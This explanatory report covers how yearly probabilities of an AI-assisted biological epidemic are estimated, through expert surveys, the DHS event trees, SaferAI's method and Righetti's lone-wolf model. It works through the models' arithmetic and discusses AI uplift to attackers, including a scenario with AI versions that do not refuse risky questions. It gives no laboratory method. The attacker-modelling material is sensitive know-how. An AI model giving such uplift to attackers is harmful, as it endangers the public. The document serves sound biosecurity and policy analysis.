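# Annual probability estimates for AI-enabled biological catastrophe: how they are built and what they depend on

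## What does a yearly risk figure for an AI-assisted biological attack mean?

Several research groups have estimated how likely people are to start a large epidemic in a given year, and how much artificial intelligence (AI) raises that likelihood. They do this by asking experts and experienced forecasters, by building models that multiply together the probabilities of each step of an attack, and most recently by asking AI systems. The results mostly fall between about 0.1% and 1.5% a year. AI companies already test their models for biological skills, but a test score alone doesn't show how much more likely an epidemic has become. The research groups are trying to estimate that increase.

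The best-known figure comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, according to the summary memo from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. The median expert's estimate was 1.5% if an AI system could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

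The 0.3% is a baseline risk, the estimated annual probability without the AI capability in question. The 1.5% is a conditional estimate, a probability that assumes something else is true. Marginal risk is the difference between the two, here 1.2 percentage points. The same change can be described as a fivefold increase, which is equally correct but sounds worse. Conditions can also lower an estimate. For one AI scenario, the median expert estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% when the scenario also included safeguards on AI models and mandatory checks by DNA manufacturers on their customers and orders.

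The subtraction only approximates the risk that the capability adds. The survey's baseline was an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already accounted for whatever chance each respondent gave to AI reaching the capability by then. A respondent who thought that chance was 10%, and who gave the two median answers, must have put the risk without the capability at about 0.17%, which makes the marginal risk 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.2. An AI system that beats the virologists early would also be a sign of fast progress in general, so part of the jump to 1.5% may reflect other things that respondents expect to come with fast progress.

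Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the 1.5% then became the current estimate. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked a similar question of a different panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median answer was 0.3% again. The second panel may have disagreed with the first, or the experts who said 1.5% may have pictured something more dangerous than a good test score.

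### How a yearly chance accumulates

To find the chance over a longer stretch, start from the probability that nothing happens. If p is the annual probability, a quiet year has probability 1 − p, and n quiet years in a row have probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A constant risk of 0.3% a year gives a total risk of about 3% over ten years and 14% over fifty, while 1.5% a year gives about 14% and 53%. Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives nearly the same result while the total is small, but overshoots as the total grows. At 1.5% a year over fifty years, it gives 75% instead of 53%.

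The formula can also convert a probability for a whole period into a yearly one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which analyzes the value of scientific progress with its dangers included, uses it this way for probabilities covering the period to 2100. A 3.65% chance over 77 years comes to about 0.05% a year, and a 30.1% chance to about 0.46%.

In both directions, the calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and that the years are independent of one another. Neither assumption is likely to hold. AI systems improve, safeguards are added and removed, and the 0.3% was a forecast for 2028 only. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of forecasts made by leading AI models, shows how much a rate can change. The launch announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), puts the chance of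 a global catastrophe of any kind caused by AI, not just an epidemic, at 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The last two figures imply a rate of about 0.3% a year between 2030 and 2050, about thirty times the rate for the coming year. Carrying the first year's rate forward would give only about 0.24% by 2050.

The risk in one year is not independent of what happened in earlier years. A successful attack might inspire imitators, or provoke a clampdown that makes the next one harder. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points out that terrorism comes in waves, with jihadist attacks in the West rising from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s.

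Uncertainty about the true rate also makes the years dependent on one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 3% a year or zero. The forecast for the first year is then 1.5%. Over fifty years, the chance of an attack is 39%, well below the 53% that the formula gives for a steady 1.5%, because if the true rate is zero, no attack ever happens. Each year without an attack also makes a rate of zero a little more likely, so the forecaster should lower the figure as time passes.

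### Probabilities, medians and ranges

The 0.3% is a degree of belief, since nobody can repeat 2028 a thousand times and count the epidemics. It corresponds to the odds at which a forecaster would take either side of a bet. Such figures can still be checked loosely against outcomes, because if a forecaster assigns 0.3% to each of a thousand different events, about three should happen. One event gives very little evidence of whether a forecast was right. Suppose one forecaster says 0.3% a year and another says 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would favour the first by a factor of only about 1.13, while an epidemic in the first year would favour the second by a factor of five.

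Righetti gave forecasters a list of familiar small probabilities for comparison: about 5% a year for a pandemic with 100,000 deaths, about 1% for one the size of COVID-19, and one in a million for being struck by lightning. The 0.3% figure, or one in 333, is about 3,000 times the lightning figure. Even the conditional 1.5% is well below the 5% for ordinary pandemics of roughly the same minimum size.

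Both headline figures are medians, so half the experts gave a higher number and half a lower one. The median is the same whether the highest answer was 2% or 50%, so a single extreme answer has little effect on it, but it also doesn't show how worried the most worried experts are. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. The top quarter of answers adds at least 0.25 percentage points to the mean and the next quarter at least 0.075, so the mean was at least about 0.33%, which is higher than the median. A handful of answers at 10% or 20% would raise the mean to several times that.

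The difference matters most for expected deaths, the average yearly toll across all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Righetti gives a made-up example of an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The most likely death toll is 10,000, but the mean is about 1.05 million (Righetti gives 1.4 million, which looks like a mistake). Nearly all of the mean comes from the worst case, so a calculation based on typical outcomes would miss most of the expected deaths.

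Righetti estimates the annual probability of an epidemic from a lone-wolf attack, meaning one by up to five people whom no state or organisation directs, at 0.15%. The 90% credible interval, a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold difference. If AI systems passed certain tests of laboratory and planning help, the estimate would rise to 1.05%, with an interval from 0.15% to about 13%. Many of the unknowns, such as how many people would ever try, push both estimates up or down together, so the considerable overlap between the intervals does not imply that AI might make no difference.

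The error bars on the chart in the Forecasting Research Institute's memo show a 95% confidence interval for the median, which describes how far the middle answer might shift with a different sample of experts. With enough experts, the bars would shrink to almost nothing, even if every expert remained very unsure.

### The figures count different events

Published figures rarely refer to the same event. The table lists the main definitions, including those from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

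| Source | Harm that counts | Do accidents count? | Whose actions count? | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 survey | More than 100,000 deaths in 2028 | Memo says only "human-caused" | No limit stated | No |
| Righetti, lone-wolf model | More than 10,000 excess deaths within three years | No | One to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation | No |
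| Parry and colleagues, later survey | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028 | Yes | No limit stated | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI-made epidemic forecasts | Several levels, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage; equivalent illness also counts | Announcement says only "human-caused" | No limit stated | Listed among "AI-related incidents" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI-made catastrophe forecasts | Deaths of at least 10% of the world's population | Yes, in the any-cause version | No limit stated | Two versions: AI as "proximate cause", or any cause |
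| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 expert panel | Deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | Yes, in the any-cause version | No limit stated | Two versions: AI-related, or any cause |

A risk estimate can depend more on the size of the harm it counts than on anything else. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts on the same panel gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The threshold can also change which group gives the higher estimate. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that, in a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in biological risk expected more uses of biological weapons with at least 1,000 deaths than superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000.

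Counting economic damage broadens the definition of the event, since an outbreak that killed relatively few people could qualify by shutting down trade and travel. A broader event is at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. Parry and colleagues used a definition at least as broad as the 2025 survey's, but the median estimate was 0.3% in both. This is weak evidence because the panels were different people, but it suggests that respondents may not adjust such small estimates very precisely to the wording.

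Leaving out accidents matters more than it may seem. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that assessments have concentrated on deliberate misuse, while AI is also likely to bring more people into advanced biological work and so create more chances for an accidental release. The report describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less harmful. A model limited to attacks omits accidents from both its total risk estimate and any estimate of the marginal risk from AI.

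Restricting which attackers count also lowers the figure. Righetti leaves out states and larger groups, and suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level of capability. Comparing the 0.15% with the 0.3% therefore doesn't show that lone wolves make up half of the danger. Righetti's event has a lower death threshold, which makes it more likely, but it only includes attacks by a handful of undirected people, which makes it less likely.

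The last column of the table shows two ways of assigning responsibility to AI. The first defines the event as one caused by AI, so a forecaster must decide whether an epidemic counts when a person started it with a chatbot's advice. Righetti avoids that problem by counting every lone-wolf epidemic, whether or not AI was involved, and subtracting the baseline from the AI scenario, but the result then depends on two uncertain numbers instead of one.

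Every estimate depends on judgments about four conditions, whether a model states them or a forecaster makes them implicitly. Somebody must want to cause an epidemic (intent), though for an accident it is enough that somebody works with a dangerous agent. That person must have the skill to produce a working virus or other infectious agent (capability) and must obtain the materials and equipment without being stopped (access). Once released, the agent must pass from person to person (spread). Each infected person has to infect more than one other on average, or the outbreak dies out. An agent that does not pass between people can kill those it reaches directly but cannot start an epidemic. To cause an epidemic, an attack needs all four conditions, so the estimate multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones, and a very small value for any of them keeps the total small.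 In the published scenarios, AI mainly affects capability and access. Righetti also allows for AI raising intent, reasoning that people are more willing to try something when they expect it to work.

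## What kinds of model turn assumptions into a yearly probability?

Intent, capability, access and spread describe what a single attack needs. For a yearly figure, a model also needs the number of attempts, and for expected deaths it needs the harm that a success would cause. Most explicit models share one general form:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

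As an invented example, suppose two people a year make a serious attempt, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic, and such an epidemic kills 200,000 people on average. Expected deaths are then 2 × 0.001 × 200,000, or 400 a year. Multiplying only the first two numbers gives 0.002 expected epidemics a year, which is practically the same as an annual probability of 0.2% because the number is so small. Intent affects the number of attempts, and the other three conditions mainly affect the chance of success.

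### Chains and alternative routes

A chain model breaks an attack into smaller steps and estimates its chance of success by multiplying the steps' conditional probabilities, as with the four conditions. Engineers call this an AND structure because the attacker has to complete every step.

A single hard step also limits how much help with the other steps can raise the overall probability. If four steps each have a 90% chance of success and a fifth has 2%, the chance of completing all five is about 1.3%. Making the four easy steps certain would raise that only to 2%, while doubling the hard step's chance to 4% would raise it to 2.6%. An AI system could therefore become very good at helping with the easy steps without changing the risk much.

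The difficulty might instead be spread evenly. Five steps at 40% each give a total of 1.0%, close to the first example. Modest help at every step, raising each to 60%, would then bring the total to 7.8%, more than seven times as high. A test that covered only one of the five skills would show a 1.5-fold improvement and miss the gains in the other four.

Alternative routes raise the result. If an attacker can get past a step in any of several ways, the step fails only when every route fails, so for three independent routes its probability is:

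1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

This is an OR structure. If the 2% step in the first example has three such routes, each with a 2% chance, the step's probability rises to 5.9% and the whole chain's from 1.3% to 3.9%. An expert who pictures only one route will give too low a number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also allows for steps where taking one route rules out the others. An extra route then helps the attacker only if it is better than the others. Modellers can add a "leak" term for routes that nobody thought of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

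Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the exact chance of overall success if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. The common error is to multiply average success rates as though the steps were independent. Suppose that one attacker in ten is skilled and has an 80% chance of success at each of three steps, while the other nine have a 5% chance. The average success rate at each step is 12.5%, and multiplying three of those gives 0.2%. The true figure is 5.1%, about 26 times higher, because most attackers who get past the first step are skilled and will probably get past the next two. The correct conditional probabilities for the three steps are 12.5%, 53% and 77%.

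For alternative routes, ignoring dependence makes the estimate too high instead of too low. If the same people can try three routes to one goal, assuming independence gives a 33% chance that at least one works, but the true figure is 23%, because an unskilled attacker tends to fail at all three. Whether a whole model comes out too low or too high depends on how much of it consists of steps that must all succeed and how much consists of alternative routes.

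### From reactor safety to bioterrorism

In 2004 a presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006, basing it on probabilistic risk assessment, a technique borrowed from nuclear engineering for estimating how often a complex system such as a reactor will fail. Analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, give each event a probability, and multiply the probabilities along each sequence.

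DHS laid out its sequences as an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each later one. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 review requested by DHS, reports that the tree had 17 stages, beginning with how often terrorists would attack, and that DHS ran it separately for each of 28 biological agents. In theory, one agent's tree could have about 350 million paths, though the largest that DHS reported had 192,928. Experts supplied thousands of conditional probabilities, each as a range of possible values. DHS then produced 500 versions of each tree using Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times to see the spread of results.

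The assessment did not publish a yearly probability. DHS divided every result by the total risk, so the average risks of the 28 agents added up to one and the ranking had no absolute scale. The National Research Council committee objected that decision makers need some sense of how large the risks are. DHS (2008) replied that its customers, including White House staff, wanted relative risk, and that removing the division was a "push of a button" change.

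The committee also recommended simplifying the tree by dropping two stages: attack frequency, which it called "a distracting embellishment", and repeated attacks, since every assumption would change after the first attack. These cuts may be sensible for comparing threats, but a yearly probability requires an attack frequency, so the recent estimates of AI risk have had to include it again.

### Attackers choose, and they adapt

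The committee's most serious objection was to how DHS treated terrorists' decisions. The 2006 tree treated the choice of a target as a random event, like the failure of a reactor valve, with a probability supplied by experts. But terrorists can observe defences and pick the plan that best serves their aims, so the committee argued that the probability of each choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had fixed this and other problems.

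In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five committee members restated the case for a wider audience. They imagined applying the method to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and the choice of weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant.

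This example shows less than it seems to, because splitting a decision among many options doesn't reduce the total risk. Each option gets a small probability, but those probabilities still add up to one. The estimate of total risk is too low when attackers choose better than the experts expect. Suppose there are ten possible plans, one with a 20% chance of success and nine with a 1% chance each. If the experts assume the attacker is equally likely to choose each plan, their estimate of the chance of success is 2.9%, but an attacker who can recognise the best plan has a 20% chance.

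Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, went further and showed that a risk estimate can change the risk it describes. (Gerald Brown had also served on the committee, so the article is not an independent assessment.) In one of their examples, experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail, so the attacks ranked most likely have zero probability. Another attacker, unsure what will work, copies whichever plan the experts consider most likely to succeed. The same expert estimates could therefore be wrong for the first attacker and right for the second.

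Secrecy would prevent this, but attackers can also learn things that the defender's experts don't know. Brown and Cox describe an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for each. A defender using a conventional assessment would expect plan B and defend only against it. But the attacker might be able to find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and if not, the attacker turns to A. Defending only against B would then save 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence would save 576,000.

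The attacker's research also raises the probability of a successful attack from 60% to 72%, though neither plan has become easier. If the attacker can investigate both plans, the chance of an attack falls to 72%, but every attack succeeds. The number of attempts and their success rate are therefore hard to estimate separately. An attacker who waits for good odds makes fewer attempts, and a larger share of them succeed, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is undefined until the modeller specifies when the attacker would go ahead.

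### Alternatives and replies

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the 2008 review, compares three models that calculate attackers' choices rather than take them as inputs. The simplest keeps most of the event tree but replaces each random terrorist decision with whichever option does the most expected damage. In the second, the defender makes investments, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, and treats the consequences of each pair of choices as uncertain. The committee acknowledged that possibly none of the three would be enough alone, and it did not know how long the game-theoretic model would take to run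 on a realistic problem.

In its earlier response to a draft of the review, DHS said that its intelligence analysts considered terrorists' aims and likely reasoning when they gave their probabilities. It said that a committee member, Stephen Pollock, had argued at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. DHS also argued that the alternatives assumed an attacker who always knew which choices would do the most harm, when even the US government could not always predict that after years of modelling. It said a realistic version would require data on what terrorists believed the consequences would be, which nobody had. DHS added that a much simpler parallel scoring analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. This is modest support at best, because two methods can agree and both be wrong, and agreement about rankings is little evidence about absolute risk.

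DHS commissioned Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt to poll risk experts, who considered it reasonable, or at worst debatable, to use expert probabilities for terrorist decisions. Ezell later complained that Brown and Cox had "repackaged" limitations that he and his colleagues had already identified. In their response, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox said that asking analysts to consider what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know something the analysts don't. They proposed that the defender list the attack probabilities consistent with what is known, rather than look for a single correct one, and choose the defence with the least bad worst case.

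Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the attacker. A well-informed group can compare plans and work around defences, while a lone amateur may choose badly and never find out. The critique is also more damaging to estimates of how much a safeguard helps than to estimates of total yearly risk, which can be roughly right even if the model misjudges which plan an attacker would choose. If a model splits attackers evenly between two routes, each with a 10% chance of success, blocking one route appears to halve the risk, but the risk stays at 10% if attackers switch to the other route.

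In *Rare Events* (2009), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, raised the more basic problem that nobody can validate a model of an event that has never happened. It advised against relying on unvalidated models and suggested working on smaller pieces of the problem that researchers can test. Fifty years without an attack of a given size would make a constant rate above about 6% a year hard to believe, but that upper limit is too loose to test the published estimates. A game-theoretic model would be just as hard to test as an event tree.

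### SaferAI's six steps

The most detailed recent method comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray and colleagues designed it for several kinds of AI risk, including biological weapons, though they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. In the cyber case there were 560 possible combinations, so the team kept a small set that was plausible and covered the main ways in which AI might help.
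2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of each step, and the harm from a success. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but splitting too finely can leave out real routes, and experts may picture different attacks when they answer different parts.
3. Estimate the baseline risk, with little or no use of AI, from historical rates, case studies and expert review. As a check, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.
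4. Pick indicators of what an AI system can do. These are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, and the team ranks the tasks by difficulty. A benchmark that leading systems have nearly maxed out is no use, because it can't tell them apart.
5. Ask experts to convert the indicators into parameter values. For about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they answer a question of the form: if this were the hardest task an AI system could reliably do, how likely would an attacker using it be to complete this step? The gap between the answer and the baseline is the uplift, the improvement over the tools an attacker would otherwise use. Experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers, and then revise them.
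6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation over all the parameters to get a distribution for the total risk.

The fifth step is elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from people. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the field in question, so the team has also tried using language models to simulate experts.

Each draw in the simulation takes all its values from one expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one parameter may well be pessimistic about the others, and mixing answers from different people would hide that. The method leaves out some other connections, including the one between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect more people to try when success becomes likelier. They also warn that the method probably understates the total when rare, enormous losses dominate,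 and they recommend modelling those losses separately. This is a serious limitation for epidemics, where the worst cases can account for most expected deaths.

The cyber results are in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). In seven of its nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. No single parameter accounted for most of the increase across the models. Nine human experts worked through one of the nine scenarios, and simulated experts provided estimates at larger scale. The simulated experts closely followed the humans on probabilities but predicted a lower total risk. The report recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions.

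The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also disagreed more as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Experts would probably disagree even more about biology, because there is no record of large biological attacks comparable to the breach reports and thousands of real incidents that cybersecurity experts can use.

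### A biological model with the numbers missing

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues applied SaferAI's method to biology. They were looking for a common minimum standard for the risk limits that AI companies set for themselves. Their model multiplies the expected number of attacks per year by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the casualties from a successful attack. To succeed, an attacker must complete six stages, from planning to evading detection. The probability of completing each stage is conditional on completing the earlier ones and on the attacker's skill.

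Four of the stages are single steps that an attacker must complete. The other two, acquisition and delivery, are OR structures, in which any one of several routes is enough, because an attacker might be able to substitute one route for another. Treating each of these two stages as a single route would make the total probability too low. Anterola and colleagues leave open whether there are enough real alternatives to justify the OR structures, and whether experts' answers would properly reflect the dependence between stages. The answers to both questions could differ between a novice and a trained team.

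This structure can have the same bottleneck as the invented chain of four easy steps and one hard one. AI might help a lot with the stages that depend on information but raise the overall probability only a little while the physical and practical stages remain difficult. Anterola and colleagues find this reassuring only temporarily, since AI tools and laboratory automation may make those stages easier too.

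The paper gives no values for attack frequency or casualties and doesn't calculate an overall probability of success, so it produces neither a yearly probability nor an expected death toll. Anterola and colleagues explain that sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that experts would have to estimate every term by imagining attacks that have not happened. They found no published biological study that estimated every stage of the chain against an explicit baseline and had been validated across companies. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling. Righetti's lone-wolf model has only six parameters and does assign a value to each.

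## How does one published model arrive at its figure?

Righetti built the lone-wolf model at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, to turn the results of capability tests into risks. If a trial found that an AI system enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory, how much likelier would an epidemic become? The model's answer is a product of six numbers:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × yearly rate of trying × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

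The model counts people with a given level of education who could also afford the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered, given how long such people tend to persist. Operational success is the share of those who could also handle tasks that a laboratory trial leaves out, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. The rate of trying is the share who would spend at least a month of a given year trying to cause an epidemic. The last two numbers are the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people and the death toll if it does. Leaving out the death toll gives the annual probability of an epidemic.

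Righetti starts with the people who could succeed and then asks how many would try, whereas Anterola and colleagues start with the number of attacks. This amounts to the same multiplication in a different order. Starting with people makes it easy to use statistics on university degrees and the results of trials. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists Righetti's model among early attempts to quantify AI risk. It also describes a formula with only three terms: the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that harm follows. Righetti works mostly on the chance of misuse, which the shorter formula leaves as one number.

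### What the model leaves out

The model counts attackers as lone wolves even if they share a terrorist group's ideology, as long as the group does not direct them. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, would not count because more than five of its members worked on weapons. The letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 would not count either, because the model covers only epidemics and the bacterium in the letters does not spread between people.

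Righetti chose epidemics because few other biological attacks could kill as many people. Attacks with agents that don't spread would cause more than 1,000 expected deaths a year only if more than ten a year each killed over 100 people. Righetti considers that unlikely, though a well-resourced group might manage a much larger attack of this kind. Righetti chose lone wolves because they are among the least able attackers today, so AI has more room to change what they can do.

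Critics of this choice include Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank. In an article that Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they describe the field as "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". Righetti's report calls for separate analyses of states and larger groups, so it does not really contradict them.

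### The baseline by hand

Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups: people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("graduates" below), and others of working age. Righetti chose each central value by judgement, informed by statistics, past cases, interviews and surveys. The last column of the table is the product of the other four.

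| Group | People | Laboratory success | Operational success | Rate of trying, per year | Expected releases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 0.3 per million | 0.0059 |
| Graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 per million | 0.0016 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 0.01 per million | 0.0003 |

Of the 150,000 PhDs, 20% (30,000) could make the virus, and 65% of those (19,500) could also carry out the rest of an attack. At 0.3 releases per million such people per year, they would produce 0.00585 releases a year, or about a 0.59% chance of a release each year. The graduates add 0.16% and the others about 0.03%, for a total of 0.77%. A release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic is about 0.15%, as Righetti reports.

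The report's summary table lists the others' laboratory success as 0.1% instead of 0.05%, but using the higher value would raise the result only to 0.16%.

The match is partly luck, because Righetti's figures come from 100,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation and the intermediate ones differ from those in the hand calculation. For the yearly chance of an attack, the report gives 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for graduates, 0.05% for others and 1% for all three together. The separate figures add up to half of the total, which makes sense if they are medians. When a few simulated futures have very high values, the median of a sum can be well above the sum of the medians. The hand calculation is still useful for seeing what each assumption does, but it isn't accurate to two decimal places.

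PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk. They are 20 times as likely as graduates to succeed in the laboratory and, by assumption, ten times as likely to try. If Righetti had treated everyone as one population, with a single average for each parameter, the product would have been about 0.02%, less than a seventh of the reported figure, because separate averages don't reflect that the people most able to attack are also the most likely to try. Dividing people into three groups corrects for much of this, but not for the same pattern within a group. The true risk would be higher than the model's estimate if the most skilled graduates were also the most willing to attack, and lower if they were the least willing. Righetti suggests that later models could link skill and willingness directly.

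The probability of operational success has to be conditional on laboratory success, so Righetti sets it higher for graduates than the roughly 20% estimated for novices in general. The figure for graduates is 50% in the text but 26% in the table. Using 50% for graduates and others would raise the baseline only from 0.15% to 0.19%. One of the model's eleven outside reviewers wrote that the two kinds of success were "too intertwined" to know how to adjust one for the other.

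The model also implies about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, if the rates of trying apply to everyone in each group, whether or not they could succeed. PhDs would make 0.045 of these attempts, graduates 0.6 and others 2. Roughly one in 340 would lead to a release and one in 1,700 to an epidemic. However, Righetti estimates the rate for people who could succeed. Those who could not may be less inclined to try, in which case there would be fewer attempts but the same risk.

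Righetti's 0.15% is not independent of the 0.3% that the median expert gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey. Righetti co-authored the survey and used its answers as evidence for several of the inputs, although the report says that Righetti did not know about the 0.3% when making the estimate. The closeness of the two figures is therefore only weak support for either.

### A misleading label

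The report's detailed table gives operational success rates of 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other two groups, which fits the text's explanation that PhDs should find this stage easier. The summary table lists almost the same numbers, 67% and 33%, but describes them as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped". That label would make a PhD twice as likely to fail at this stage as somebody with no scientific training.

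The arithmetic also shows that the label is wrong. With success rates of 65% and 26%, the hand calculation gives 97,500 people who could carry out an attack, close to the 89,000 that Righetti reports. Treating the summary table's numbers as failure rates gives about 211,000. The annual probability still comes to 0.15%, because the lower figure for PhDs and the higher figures for everyone else happen to cancel out, so checking only the baseline would not reveal the error. In Righetti's first AI scenario, where graduates matter much more, the same misreading gives an annual probability of 2.4% instead of 1.1%.

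### When AI acts as a coach

Righetti defines the first AI scenario, here called the coaching scenario, by the results of two imagined trials. In one, a hundred graduates in a laboratory have three months, $100,000 to spend and a financial reward for producing a live sample of a known virus. All of them may use the internet. Some may also use AI systems about as good as the best of 2023, and the rest may use the best current systems, in versions that don't refuse risky questions. The scenario requires the current systems to raise the success rate by ten percentage points.

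In the other trial, which tests planning, graduates spend two weeks designing an attack with help from AI. Judges appointed by the US national security community must give the plans an average score of at least 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5. The scenario also assumes that nobody adds new safeguards in response to these results.

To represent the scenario, Righetti raises graduates' chance of success in the laboratory from 1% to 11%. PhDs' chance doubles to 40%, on the reasoning that a system able to teach novices would also help experts. Others' chance rises to 1%, but this change is missing from the note explaining the adjustments. The rate of trying doubles for graduates and others, because people may be more willing to attempt something they expect to work. Every other value stays the same.

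For PhDs, the calculation is now 150,000 × 40% × 65% × 0.3 per million, or a 1.17% chance of a release each year. For graduates, 20 million × 11% × 26% × 0.06 per million gives 3.43%, and for others, 200 million × 1% × 26% × 0.02 per million gives 1.04%. The total is 5.64%, and 20% of that is about 1.1%. Righetti's simulation gives 1.05%, rounded to 1.0% in the abstract.

Only some of this increase comes directly from the trial result. The next table adds the changes one at a time.

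| Change | Annual probability after the change |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Rate of trying doubles for graduates and others | 1.13% |

The laboratory trial would measure only the first of these changes, which brings the risk to about 0.5%. The other changes are judgements about what else would be true if AI could do this. Without the assumed rise in attempts, the result is about 0.7%, so this assumption accounts for nearly half the increase over the baseline.

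The order of the rows affects how much each change seems to matter. If the rate of trying doubled first, before anyone became more capable, the risk would rise only from 0.15% to 0.19%. Doubling it last adds 0.45 percentage points because by then many more graduates and others are capable. Righetti stresses this interaction and warns that leaving it out could lead to a large underestimate.

The reviewers disagreed about whether to include the rise in attempts. One considered including it but decided it was "too speculative", while another expected attempts to increase "across the board", with the biggest jump perhaps among graduates. Righetti's version also applies the reasoning unevenly, because it doubles PhDs' chance of success in the laboratory too but leaves their rate of attempts unchanged. Doubling that rate as well would bring the result to about 1.4%.

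### From a trial to a population

The step from the laboratory trial to the 11% is open to doubt. The baseline rate of laboratory success is an average over people who give up at different points, and Righetti estimates that only about a third of those who put in at least one month would continue for three. Participants in the trial, however, have three months and are paid to succeed. Adding the full ten points to the average assumes that AI would help people who quit early as much as those who last the three months.

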